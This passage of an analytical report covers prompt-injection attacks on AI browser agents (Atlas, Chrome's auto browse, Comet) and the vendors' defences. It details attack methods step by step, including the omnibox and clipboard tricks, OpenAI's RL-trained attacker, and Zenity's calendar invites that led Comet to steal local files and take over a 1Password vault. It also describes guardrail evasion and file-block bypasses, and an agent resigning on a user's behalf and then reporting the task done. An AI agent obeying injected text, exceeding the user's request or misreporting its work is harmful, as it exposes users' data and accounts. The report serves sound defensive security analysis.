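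Nolan's December article instead describes Watch Mode as a requirement that users confirm actions such as sending messages or making payments, which OpenAI treats as a separate safeguard. A confirmation request would hold up a payment if the user left the room. Watch Mode, as Stuckey described it, would not, because it detects only whether the user has changed tabs.

### The first week of attacks

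On launch day, a researcher who posts as P1njc70r put barely legible grey text in a Google Docs file and asked ChatGPT in Atlas to summarise the document. ChatGPT replied "Trust No AI", as the text had told it to. Tangermann reports that The Register reproduced the result. The only consequence was a wrong answer, so the test showed that Atlas could follow instructions in a document, but not that a document could make the agent send an email or reveal data. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, told The Register that OpenAI's controls made attacks harder, but that carefully written web content could still make Atlas use its tools.

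Another user attacked the clipboard, which was not on either list of limits. A web page can include a button that copies text when clicked. When the agent clicked an ordinary-looking button of this kind, the page replaced whatever the user had copied with a malicious link. The agent did not have to obey any injected instruction. According to Nolan's October article, a user who later pasted the link could end up on a phishing site and lose login details, including multi-factor codes.

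On 28 October, OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's. Whatever a page copies during an agent task no longer reaches the user's clipboard, whether or not the model detects the attack. OpenAI did not mention the demonstration in the release notes, so the change may already have been planned.

NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, found a weakness in Atlas's address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) describes a string that begins like a web address but contains a deliberate error, followed by instructions in plain English. A user copies the string, perhaps with a "Copy link" button on the attacker's page, and pastes it into the address bar. Atlas can't open it as an address, so it treats the whole string as a request from the user.

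OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions on websites, but here the attacker's words arrived as the user's own message, which the model is supposed to obey, so making the model better at distinguishing user messages from page content would not help.

In NeuralTrust's demonstration, Atlas opened the company's own website. Jordà also suggests that an attacker could have the agent delete a user's files in Google Drive, but he presents no test of this. The attack requires the user to paste the text without noticing the instructions at the end. NeuralTrust found and published the problem on the same day, 24 October, so OpenAI had little or no chance to fix it first.

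Jordà mainly proposed that Atlas never turn a failed address into a request and that it make the user choose between opening a page and asking ChatGPT. That would be a simple code fix. The release notes up to March 2026 don't mention it, but they also leave out a security update that OpenAI announced in December, so its absence is poor evidence that the problem remained.

SquareX also got Atlas to visit a fake login page for Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Axios. If the limit on passwords held, the agent could not have filled in the user's saved login there, though the user could still have typed it in.

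Coverage of Atlas often cites Brave's launch-day post, in which Chaikin and Kaul Sahib reported tests of Comet and Fellou, not Atlas. Their claim that the problem affected all AI browsers was a reasonable inference about Atlas, and P1njc70r's document soon supported it.

### Stuckey's reply

Willison's main complaint on launch day was that OpenAI had not explained how Atlas resisted injected instructions. He wrote that the risks "still feel insurmountably high to me" and that the main defence seemed to be a user watching the agent at all times. Stuckey replied to this kind of criticism in a post on X on 22 October. He wrote that OpenAI had tested Atlas extensively, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added overlapping safeguards and systems to detect attacks. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

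Stuckey gave credentials as an example of what an attacker might get the agent to leak. An agent barred from saved passwords could still leak credentials, because people email passwords to each other and keep them in shared documents, and websites send login codes by email.

Willison welcomed the detail. He thought OpenAI was well suited to one of the measures, a system for responding quickly to new attacks, because it could watch for attacks across all its users. It could then block a new attack soon after it appeared, though too late for the first victims. He was less impressed by the layers of safeguards, arguing that in security "99% is a failing grade" because an attacker can keep trying until something works. That argument applies to defences that lower the chance of success, but it has less force against a limit such as logged-out mode, where repeated attempts don't give the agent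 cookies it doesn't have.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* advised companies to be cautious with regulated, confidential or production data and warned that their existing controls did not automatically apply to Atlas.

### OpenAI trains its own attacker

On 22 December, OpenAI described how it was looking for attacks before outsiders found them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This was more pessimistic than Stuckey's "unsolved", which had left open the possibility of a solution. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had said something similar to OpenAI's view that month.

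The company had built an attacker from a large language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The attacker learned from whether its injected text made the browser agent carry out a harmful task.

While planning an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator predicts how the browser agent would behave if it encountered the text, and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the text, and may repeat the process several times before producing a final version.

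The record matters because a harmful task can take many steps. If an attack fails at step 30, the attacker learns little from knowing only that it failed, but the full record shows where the agent treated the instructions as suspicious or lost track of them. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so it expects its own attacker to have an advantage over real ones. The company also chose reinforcement learning because it can handle rewards that come only at the end of a long task, and because it resembles how a persistent human attacker learns.

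According to OpenAI, earlier automated testing had mostly found simple failures, such as an agent outputting a particular phrase or taking one wrong step. The new attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI did not publish how many of these strategies it found or how often they worked.

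It did publish one example. The attacker placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent came across the email, took the instructions as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

None of the listed limits on code, files or passwords would have prevented this, because the agent needed only the user's email session. The task required that session, so logged-out mode would not have been practical. A confirmation request might have helped. OpenAI tells users in the same post that agents are designed to ask before sending an email, but doesn't say whether the agent asked here.

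The example also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's advice to users, which is to make specific requests and avoid broad ones, such as telling the agent to review all emails and do whatever is needed. Writing an out-of-office reply is a specific request, and the attack still succeeded. Broad requests probably make attacks easier, because almost any action could seem part of the task, but OpenAI acknowledges that specific requests don't eliminate the risk. Two months later, it made the agent more persistent at long tasks. Its example was going through hundreds of emails to find action items, which exposes the agent to a lot of text from other people.

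### What the new training changed

OpenAI trained a new version of the browser agent against the attacks, concentrating on those that the current version failed to resist, and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records to look for ways to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model and other safeguards. If it saw a new technique in real attacks, it could imitate that technique and train against it too.

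It is unclear how well this worked. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that the updated safeguards detected and blocked the resignation attack, but this is the least one would expect, since OpenAI had used that attack to improve them. A spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced the number of successful injections. Outsiders would need success rates from before and after the update, preferably on attacks not used in training, to tell whether the agent had become much safer or had mainly learned to resist the examples it was shown.

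Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but does not "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Rami McCarthy of the security firm Wiz accepted that reinforcement learning could help defenders adapt, but thought the greater problem was that browser agents combine moderate autonomy with "very high access".

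OpenAI conceded part of this, writing that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Training cannot make the model's decisions fully predictable, but OpenAI could limit the data an agent can reach by using ordinary code to guarantee that it has no cookies or no tool for reading files. In December, OpenAI put most of its effort into making the model harder to deceive and announced no new restrictions on what a deceived agent could reach.

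## December 2025 to January 2026: Chrome adds checks outside the acting model

On 8 December 2025, two weeks before OpenAI described its trained attacker, Google published the security design for an agent it was preparing to add to Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls the model that reads web pages "inherently vulnerable" to injected instructions. Google had trained Gemini on known attacks and used spotlighting, which tells the model to prefer the user's instructions to those on a page. But the main additions were checks outside that model, which could still stop an action after an attacker had deceived the model.

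Google launched the agent as "auto browse" on 28 January 2026 for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, testers had used it to collect tax documents, file expense reports and renew driving licences. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the model runs in the cloud but acts on the user's own device. Like the Atlas agent, it can therefore work in accounts where the user is already signed in.

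### A second model reviews each action

The acting model, which Parker calls the planner, reads the page and proposes the next action, such as clicking a button. Before Chrome performs the action, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether it serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can propose another. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

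The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the page itself, so text in a product review that gets the planner to open the user's email can't directly influence the critic. Parker names as influences CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind, and the dual-LLM pattern. In the dual-LLM pattern, one model reads untrusted text and another, which never receives that text, controls the tools. Chrome's version is looser because the planner both reads the pages and chooses the actions, which the critic can only approve or reject.

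Some actions are also harder for the critic to judge because it can't see the page. If a button labelled "Continue" would start a paid subscription, the critic might see only a click on "Continue" at a shop the user wanted to visit. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler.

### Limits on which sites the agent can use

The critic checks one action at a time, while Agent Origin Sets, another part of the design, limit which sites the agent can use during a task. For each session, Chrome would keep one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Information from any listed origin could go only to origins on the second list. In a shopping task, for example, a review site might be read-only, while the shop would have to be on the second list.

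The lists also apply to frames, which are sections of a page loaded from another origin, often to show an advertisement. If a frame's origin isn't on either list, Chrome would not send its contents to the model. Injected instructions in an unrelated advertisement would never reach the agent, and a hostile page could not get the agent to copy private text out of a frame from another site. This part is a hard limit because the model cannot leak text it never received.

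Parker describes "gating functions" that decide which origins belong on the lists by judging whether each is relevant to the task. When the planner wants to open a new site, the gating function is a variant of the critic. Agent Origin Sets therefore use code to keep the agent to the lists, but rely partly on a model to decide which origins are on them.

Chrome also uses ordinary code to check web addresses that the planner writes itself, and allows only known, public ones. An address containing the user's emails, as in Trail of Bits' exploit against Comet, should fail this check. When a page redirects the agent to a new origin, as also happened in that exploit, Chrome submits the move to the same critic.

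Parker writes that the first version tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and act, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks. In December, the separate list of read-only origins was still only a plan. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Gemini in Chrome in late January and early February 2026 and found that it read frames from other origins when they asked it about a page. The full design would have hidden any of those frames that were irrelevant to the task.

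### The classifier and the confirmations

Another model, a classifier, runs alongside the planner and checks every page for injected instructions. It blocks actions based on content that it classifies as a deliberate attempt to misdirect the agent. Parker concedes that it cannot flag everything. Unlike the critic, the classifier has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to find wording that it misses.

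Chrome also asks the user to approve certain steps, and some of these requests are more dependable than others. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, code checks the address against a list of sensitive sites and, if it finds a match, asks the user for approval. A deceived planner can't skip this check, but it covers only the sites on the list. Chrome also asks before signing in to a site with a saved password.

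For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Chrome has to recognise such an action before it can ask the user about it, and the purpose of a button on an unfamiliar site may be unclear. The user can also follow a log of the agent's steps and stop the task at any time.

### One purchase through all the checks

Suppose a user asks Gemini to find a plain T-shirt at two shops and buy the cheaper one. A customer review at the second shop contains injected instructions to open the user's webmail and look for a discount code. With Parker's whole design in place, the task should go roughly like this:

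1. The planner proposes to open the first shop. The gating function judges that a clothing shop is relevant, and code confirms that the address is public and not on the sensitive list. Chrome adds the shop to the task's origins and opens the page.
2. The planner reads the price. It doesn't receive an advertisement on the same page, because the advertisement comes from an unrelated origin.
3. The planner opens the second shop after the same checks and reads its page, including the hostile review. The classifier examines the page too. If it recognises the attack, Chrome blocks any action based on the review.
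4. If the classifier misses the attack, the planner may propose to open the webmail. The gating function hasn't read the review. It has to judge whether a webmail site is relevant to buying a T-shirt, and it should refuse.
5. The planner returns to the cheaper shop and proposes to click "Add to cart". The critic approves, since this serves the request.
6. The shop requires a login. Chrome asks the user for permission and signs in with the saved password.
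7. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to finish the purchase.

The checks are less likely to help if the injected instructions stay close to the task. An attacker could write in the review that the more expensive shirt will be discounted at checkout. The shop is already an approved origin, and the user asked the agent to put a shirt in the cart. The critic can't see the page, so it may not detect that the agent has picked the wrong shirt. The user would have to notice the price before paying.

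### How Chrome decides that a site is relevant

Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that it was unclear how Google decides whether an origin is relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker partly answers the second question by stating that the gating functions do not receive untrusted web content, but doesn't explain how those functions determine relevance or exactly what information they do receive.

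The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, gives some further detail. In the version from June 2026, Chrome makes these checks when the agent's tab is about to open a new address:

- It applies any rules set by the user's employer, then a list of sites that Google allows or blocks outright.
- If neither settles the matter, it lets the agent move freely within the same origin.
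- For a different origin, it checks the list of sensitive sites, unless the user has already approved that origin.
- If the site is not sensitive, it allows origins where the agent has already worked, or where Google's server has told it to go.
- It treats any other origin as new.

Chrome can handle a new origin by checking with Google's server, asking the user or continuing without either step. Chromium's published defaults turn off confirmation of new origins, so the browser continues, but they turn on the prompt for sensitive sites. Google can override these settings in the versions of Chrome that people use, so the defaults don't prove that auto browse ran without a relevance check. Chromium also has a trial mode in which Chrome queries the server about a new origin and records the answer without enforcing it.

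Another default allows an action to add its own destination to the approved origins. If the server sends an instruction to open a site, the browser can therefore approve that site without judging its relevance, so any such judgement would have to happen on Google's server before the instruction reaches the browser. Outsiders can read the code that enforces the lists but cannot inspect how the server decides what belongs on them. People can therefore audit only part of the design within the browser, although Parker presents it as auditable there.

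Chrome's code cancels an action if the tab moves to another origin while the browser is checking whether the agent may act on the current one. A page therefore can't get approval for one site and then switch to another before the agent clicks.

Malicious text could still influence the gating function indirectly, because the function checks new origins that the planner proposes after reading the attacker's page. If a proposal includes the planner's reason, the attacker could try to make that reason sound convincing. Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", which leaves this possibility open. A gating function that used only the user's request and the address would be safer, but it might reject sites the task needs.

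In Brave's attack on Comet, a reasonable gating function should have blocked access to Gmail, because the user had asked only for a summary of a Reddit post. OpenAI's resignation-letter example is harder to stop because the task required access to the inbox. Agent Origin Sets would have allowed the agent to read and write there, so the critic would have had to detect that a resignation letter wasn't the reply the user wanted.

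Google had published no figures on how often the checks work. Parker describes an automated system that starts with attacks written by security researchers, uses language models to vary them and tests them on the agent. It concentrates on social media posts and advertisements, which can reach many people, and on attacks that cause lasting harm, such as payments or stolen credentials. Google uses the attack success rate to judge changes to Chrome but doesn't disclose it in the post. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the security boundaries.

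Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran a limited outside test in which they asked Gemini to do whatever a test page instructed. Gemini refused, which they attributed to the model's guardrails. Because the planner itself refused, the test does not show whether the critic or the gating function would have stopped a planner that obeyed. All these checks address hostile web content, but in 2026 researchers also found flaws that let browser extensions command Gemini.

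### Saved passwords

OpenAI barred the Atlas agent from using saved passwords. Google lets its agent sign in with them but has the browser handle the password itself. According to Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini needs the user's permission before it gets help from Google Password Manager to sign in, and Password Manager "does not share your passwords with Gemini in Chrome". Parker's wording is slightly narrower. It rules out "direct access to stored passwords", which might not cover a password already filled into a page.

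According to Chromium's code, Chrome shows the user the saved logins for a site and asks which one to use. It records the choice for that origin and, in some configurations, for closely affiliated origins during the same task. Permission to use a login at a shop therefore doesn't extend to an attacker's unrelated site, a restriction that Browser Use lacked in 2025.

Permission to sign in can outlast the task for which the user gave it. Chrome's settings list the sites where the user has allowed Gemini to sign in automatically, and the user can delete entries. On those sites, an injected instruction in a later task might lead Gemini to sign in without requesting permission again.

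In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test, Gemini did not reveal a password they had typed into a masked field, although it did reveal text in an ordinary field. This is consistent with Google's claim that the model doesn't receive the password, but the test can't show whether Chrome withheld the text or Gemini declined to reveal it. The researchers typed the password themselves, so they did not test the Password Manager sign-in.

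### Saved cards and addresses

Google is much less clear about other autofill data. Its *Fill out forms automatically in Chrome* lists payment details, contact information, identity documents and travel information among the data Chrome saves and fills by default. The auto browse help page makes no promise about any of these comparable to the one about passwords.

The agent does have a tool for using this data. *Chromium Merges Fix for Form-Filling Failures in Chrome's Gemini Agent* (Dinsan, 2026) reports that the tool wrote Chrome's autofill suggestions straight into a form, which could fail if a field was hidden or the page had changed. Chromium's developers wrote a fix in which the agent clicks the first field before filling it, but they had not enabled it for ordinary users as of June 2026. Chromium's code also contains a dialog in which the user chooses between autofill suggestions.

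The browser can fill in an address without first showing it to the model, but the address usually stays visible in the form. Gemini could read visible text in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test, so it could probably read a filled address too, and perhaps a card number if the site didn't mask the digits.

The timing of the user's approval also matters. Chrome is supposed to leave the final payment to the user, which should prevent the agent from completing an order like Comet's at Guardio's fake Walmart shop. But a fraudulent shop's scripts can read card details as soon as they appear in the form, before anyone presses "Buy". If Chrome shows the autofill dialog before filling in the card details, the user can refuse before the shop receives anything. Google doesn't state on the help page that Chrome always shows the dialog first.

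Google Pay also has an agentic checkout feature for selected merchants in the United States, and Google says it encrypts the payment details and keeps them private. This is a separate service, so the assurance doesn't necessarily apply when auto browse fills in a card at an ordinary shop.

### Changes to the help page by August 2026

Google left the promise about passwords on its auto browse help page unchanged from April to August 2026. It changed several other parts of the page, mostly as the agent gained access to more information.

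In April, Gemini started work once a user described a task. By 27 July, Google had added a step in which Gemini presents a plan and the user presses "Start Task". The user is supposed to check that Gemini has understood the request and the personal information involved. This could expose a misunderstanding early, but Google doesn't explain whether Chrome then prevents the agent from departing from the plan. If an injected instruction can change the plan after the user approves it, the approval offers little protection against injection.

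Google also broadened its description of data sharing. In April, it warned that Gemini could share information from the chat with websites, especially when using connected apps such as Google Workspace. By July, Google told users that auto browse worked across their open tabs, that Gemini could choose which sites to visit, and that it might share personal information with those sites.

By 26 August, Google had added an explicit statement that auto browse can use the same sites as the user, including sites where they are signed in. This probably clarified existing behaviour, since Parker had discussed the risk to signed-in sites in December.

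The August version also covers Gemini Spark, an assistant that can use auto browse for its tasks. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Google initially limited these browser features to the United States. Spark can work in the user's own Chrome, using their sessions and, with permission, their saved logins. It can also use a separate remote browser, for example when the user's computer is off. If a site in the remote browser requires a login, the task stops until the user takes over.

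### How the limits compared with other products

Google and OpenAI made different choices about almost every kind of data. For Atlas, the table uses the release notes of 21 October 2025.

| Data | Auto browse in Chrome | Source for Chrome | Atlas agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords | Chrome can sign in with the user's permission; Gemini does not receive the password | Google, August 2026 | Cannot use them |
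| Autofill data | A tool writes autofill suggestions into forms | Dinsan, June 2026 | Cannot use it |
| Sessions | Can use sites where the user is signed in | Google, August 2026 | Can use them, except in logged-out mode |
| Files | Can fill in forms with information from a PDF | Google, January 2026 | Cannot access the file system or download files |
| History | The agent's visits appear with a special icon | Google, August 2026 | The agent's visits do not appear |

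OpenAI's list is stricter than Google's about passwords, autofill and files. Google explains more fully how it enforces its restrictions, and a Chrome user can check the history afterwards to see where a deceived agent went. Google has not published a general ban on local files like OpenAI's, but Chromium's default settings block a type of file picker that websites use to request access to local files, and leave the user to choose where to save a download when the browser asks.

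Anthropic's safety guidance for Claude for Chrome, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner summarise, describes blocking the agent entirely from sensitive sites such as banks, whereas Chrome's own agent asks the user and can then continue. Claude normally asked the user to approve its plans, but a setting called "Act without asking", which Anthropic labelled "HIGH RISK", removed these requests. Claude could also run its own JavaScript in web pages, which OpenAI had ruled out for Atlas.

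The same researchers' tests of the assistants in Brave and Microsoft Edge show how those assistants behaved in early 2026, which may differ from what their makers promised. Copilot in Edge read text from several open tabs without asking, even when the tabs belonged to different sites. But it did not click or type in pages, so injected instructions could not have made it submit that text through a form.

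Brave's Leo assistant asked for permission to read other tabs and took no actions on pages. A separate browser profile, with its own cookies and saved logins, is one way to provide the separation Brave proposed in August 2025. An agent confined to a new profile would start much like Atlas in logged-out mode.

Comet was closer to Chrome and Atlas. It could type into pages and use the user's signed-in accounts, although in the tests it would not fill in password fields. Perplexity had announced in October that Comet would need the user's permission before logging in or completing a purchase.

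In their advice to users, updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner were most cautious about Claude for Chrome because it could run code in pages. They placed Gemini in Chrome among the other riskier products, with Atlas and Comet, despite Google's extra checks. They considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their agents could do less. The ranking mainly reflects what each agent could do, since the researchers had no working injection to test Chrome's checks with.

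## January to March 2026: injected instructions reach local files and a password vault

Zenity Labs is the research arm of Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents. In autumn 2025, it showed that a calendar invitation containing injected instructions could lead the agent in Perplexity's Comet to open files on the user's disk and send their contents to an attacker. A similar invitation led the agent into the user's 1Password vault and then to a takeover of the whole account.

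Zenity (2026) announced the attacks on 3 March 2026, after Perplexity and 1Password had changed their products in January and February. It called the two attacks on Comet PerplexedBrowser. They belong to a wider family of attacks, which Zenity called PleaseFix, that affects agents from several companies. In PleaseFix, the attacker persuades the agent to act. The name plays on ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their computer.

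### A calendar invitation opens the user's files

A browser can open folders and documents on the user's own disk through addresses that begin with file://. This is fairly safe in an ordinary browser, because the user has to ask for the file. Zenity found that Comet's agent could also open these addresses and would browse the user's folders when asked.

Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, said Perplexity had not limited which files the agent could reach, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. The model therefore decided when a task required the user's files. OpenAI had ruled out file access for the Atlas agent on 21 October 2025, the day before Zenity reported the problem in Comet.

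The attack needed no malware and no flaw in the browser's code. The user had to be signed in to a calendar in Comet, have a file worth stealing, and ask the agent to accept the attacker's meeting. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes what followed:

1. The attacker sent an invitation to a job interview, with believable names, an agenda and a time. The injected instructions came after a long run of blank lines, where a person would see them only by scrolling down.
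2. The user asked Comet to accept the meeting, and the agent read the whole description.
3. The hidden text claimed that the normal button for accepting was broken, and directed the agent to a website.
4. The website gave more instructions, in Hebrew, and presented the task as a treasure hunt. A button on the page took the agent to a file:// address.
5. The agent searched the folders, opened a file of dummy passwords and read it.
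6. The website had told the agent to turn what it found into a "code" and open a web address containing it. When the agent did so, the request carried the contents of the file to the attacker's server.

Trail of Bits had extracted Gmail messages from Comet in the same way before the browser launched. Perplexity had fixed the flaws the firm demonstrated, but an agent that had read private data could still send it out by opening a page.

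Zenity calls the attack "zero-click" because the user does nothing after asking Comet to accept the meeting. The injected text also made Comet open the website in the background, so the calendar stayed on the screen while the agent worked in the side panel. A user who opened the panel could have watched the steps. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the data, and in the background version it gave no warning.

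The attackers designed much of the injection to get past the model's guardrails. Comet gives the model a numbered list of the buttons on a page, and the attackers wrote their instruction in the form of a numbered button. They had also extracted Comet's system prompt, the standing instructions that Perplexity gives the model, and copied the format it used for internal reminders. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a text's source largely by its style. Zenity found that guardrails were easier to evade in Hebrew, and the website avoided words such as "password". Zenity calls the result "intent collision", in which the agent combines the user's request and the attackers' instructions into one plan and treats opening a file as a step towards accepting a meeting.

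Zenity doesn't say how often the attack worked. Its researchers used one Google account for the attacker and another for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many ordinary requests. A real attacker could practise the same way and then send the victim a single invitation. Zenity profits from alarm about AI agents, but Perplexity reproduced the attack and classified it as critical, so it almost certainly worked.

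### A similar invitation opens the vault

When 1Password became Comet's security partner in September 2025, a 1Password employee assured users that neither Perplexity nor Comet had access to their encrypted vaults. Zenity reported the vault attack to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November. The agent had read a password on 1Password's website, where users can view their saved logins, without accessing the encrypted data.

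Besides the invitation, the attack required the user to have the 1Password extension installed, unlocked, and set to sign in to 1Password's website automatically, which was the default. Zenity Labs' second *PerplexedBrowser* post reports that the extension also stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so someone who unlocked it in the morning could be exposed for most of a working day.

The invitation again hid its instructions below ordinary meeting details, this time as a story in a mix of Hebrew and English. The agent opened 1Password's website, and the extension signed it in. It searched for a saved login, opened the entry and revealed the password, which the site normally masks. It then put the username and password into a web address and opened that address, which sent them to the attacker. Comet returned to the calendar and reported that it had completed the task.

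In a longer version, the agent took over the account. It opened the settings and started to change the password. The extension filled in the current password, and the agent entered a new one the attacker had chosen. After a password change, 1Password offers an Emergency Kit, which contains the account's email address and Secret Key. The agent read both and sent them out.

The Secret Key is a code generated on the user's own device, and 1Password keeps no copy that it could recover. This attacker had both the key and the account password, which are both required to sign in on a new device.

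Multi-factor authentication, which requires another proof of identity at login, would have stopped the attacker from signing in with the stolen details. If the user's employer managed logins through single sign-on, the agent could not have changed the password without an administrator's approval. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from reading individual logins in the unlocked vault.

### Why encryption didn't protect the vault

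Encryption protects a vault from someone who obtains the stored data without the keys. But a password manager has to decrypt passwords for its owner to use them, and once the user has unlocked it, it shows or fills them for whoever is operating the browser. Comet's agent was operating the user's browser, so it could click the same buttons and get the same results as the user.

The remaining checks applied to the website. In a later advisory, 1Password explains that its sign-in page requests authentication details from the unlocked extension, which responds only to pages on a list of 1Password's own hostnames. This stops impostor sites from getting the details, but the agent had opened the real 1Password site, so the request was valid.

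The extension fills in a login only on the site it belongs to, but this rule didn't prevent the takeover, for a similar reason. The agent needed the extension to fill in only the 1Password account password, on 1Password's own site, which the rule allows. The agent got the other passwords by reading them on the screen, which the rule doesn't cover.

### What 1Password and Zenity disagreed about

1Password began investigating the day after Zenity's report and concluded on 24 November that its product had no vulnerability. On 30 January 2026, it published *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, in which Hall and Sen (2026) write that the attack does not break the vault's encryption or design, and that "there is no bypass of 1Password's security controls". They describe the attack as a risk of the wider ecosystem that arises when an agent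 can act on untrusted text with the user's permissions.

Zenity's researchers accept most of this. They also say the flaw is not specific to 1Password. According to Zenity's announcement, 1Password believes the root cause lies in Perplexity's browser. Both companies want limits that don't depend on a model obeying its instructions.

Hall and Sen disagree with Zenity about whether a password manager should treat an agent as its user. Hall and Sen defend the extension by saying it does only what a signed-in user could do, and they leave it to customers to choose stricter settings. Zenity considers the agent an untrusted party that should be kept out of password managers. It wants both companies to turn on their strongest protections by default because, it says, users are at risk unless they opt in to them.

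1Password's statement is accurate, but it offers little comfort to a user whose passwords have been stolen. Hall and Sen point out, for example, that the extension can access only one item at a time and can't export a whole vault. That would slow down an agent copying passwords, but it doesn't help after an account takeover, because the attacker can then sign in and read everything. However, if 1Password locked the extension more often by default, every customer would have to unlock it more often, including those who never use a browser agent.

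### Perplexity blocks file addresses

Perplexity issued its fix for the file attack on 23 January 2026. Code in the browser now blocked the agent from opening or working in file:// addresses, although users could still open them. This was a hard limit, so it applied regardless of what language the injected instructions were in or how well they imitated Comet's own messages.

The code didn't recognise every address that led to a file. On 27 January, Zenity confirmed that the original attack no longer worked but reported a way round the block. Browsers have a command, "view-source:", that displays a page's source code. With this command in front of a file address, the agent could browse the user's folders again. Perplexity issued another patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity had meanwhile extended its publication deadline from 90 to 120 days.

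Zenity later evaded the block again by adding an ending to the address that made it look like a PDF or a web page, according to its *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*. The page has no date, but Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) mentioned two bypasses on 7 August. Zenity says it reported additional bypasses to Perplexity but doesn't say whether Perplexity fixed this one.

These were ordinary programming errors, much like the one in Browser Use's list of permitted domains. They show that a hard limit works only when its code recognises what it is supposed to block. A check on what the browser is about to open would probably be harder to evade than a check on how the address is written. The file block still made attacks harder, because a persuasive invitation, which had been enough before January, now worked only if the attacker also found a gap in the code. Each patch closed such a gap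 however the invitation was worded.

Zenity is more pessimistic, arguing that an agent that follows untrusted instructions will almost always find another way to reach the same target. A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August gives this some support. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports that Bargury showed a calendar invitation taking over an entire PC through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media attributes this to Comet's access to local files and reports that Perplexity has fixed the flaw.

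Zenity's own page gives a different explanation. Comet could also reach localhost, the address of programs running on the user's own computer. The agent gave the attacker a remote command line by using two such programs, Ollama and Open WebUI, which let people run language models at home. Localhost pages normally have http addresses, so a block on file:// addresses would not cover them. If Zenity's account is right, Perplexity would have needed a separate fix. SC Media's report doesn't make clear whether the company issued one.

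### The vault protections were mostly optional

TechRadar's article *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks*, which ran under a headline about stolen passwords, describes the bug as patched by the restriction on file:// addresses. That restriction protects passwords saved in a file on the disk, but not a 1Password vault, which the agent reached through an ordinary website.

1Password's main change, on 30 January, was a setting to turn off automatic sign-in to its website. Users could also make the extension require their approval before filling in a login. Perplexity announced its measures against the vault attack on 13 February.

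| Protection | Maker | Kind of limit | Did the user have to turn it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blocked from file:// addresses | Perplexity | Code | No |
| No automatic sign-in to 1Password's website | 1Password | Code | Yes |
| Confirmation before a login is filled | 1Password | Code | Yes |
| Agent disabled on chosen sites | Perplexity | Code | Yes, and the user had to list the sites |
| Better detection of injected instructions | Perplexity | Detection, which can miss attacks | No setting described |
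| More requests for confirmation by the agent | Perplexity | Model guardrail | No setting described |

Zenity says the vault attack would have been impossible with both of 1Password's settings on. Turning off automatic sign-in might not have been enough alone, because the agent could have opened the login page and had the extension fill in the password. The confirmation setting prevents this by asking in a pop-up that the agent can't see, so the agent can't approve its own request the way it could in Hossen's test. But these settings control how the agent signs in, so they would not necessarily keep it from using a session the user had already opened on 1Password's website in another tab.

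Perplexity's option to disable the agent on chosen sites would have stopped the whole attack if the user had listed 1Password. Zenity considers it the strongest of Perplexity's three changes because it works regardless of what the model has read. Both this option and the file block are hard limits, but the file block protected every Comet user who installed the update, while the site list protected only those who knew about the danger, found the settings page and added their password manager. People who had read about the attack were the most likely to do this, but they were probably also the least likely to leave a vault unlocked while using an agent.

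Companies can reduce this problem because 1Password lets administrators decide whether team members may use automatic sign-in. One informed administrator can therefore protect a whole organisation, but home users have to choose the setting themselves.

Perplexity could have blocked password managers from the start. Few people need an agent to browse their vault, so blocking those sites would be much less inconvenient than blocking email. Perplexity instead relied by default on better detection and more frequent requests for confirmation. Zenity expects attackers to find new wording that the detection misses, and warns that users who see too many requests will approve them without reading them.

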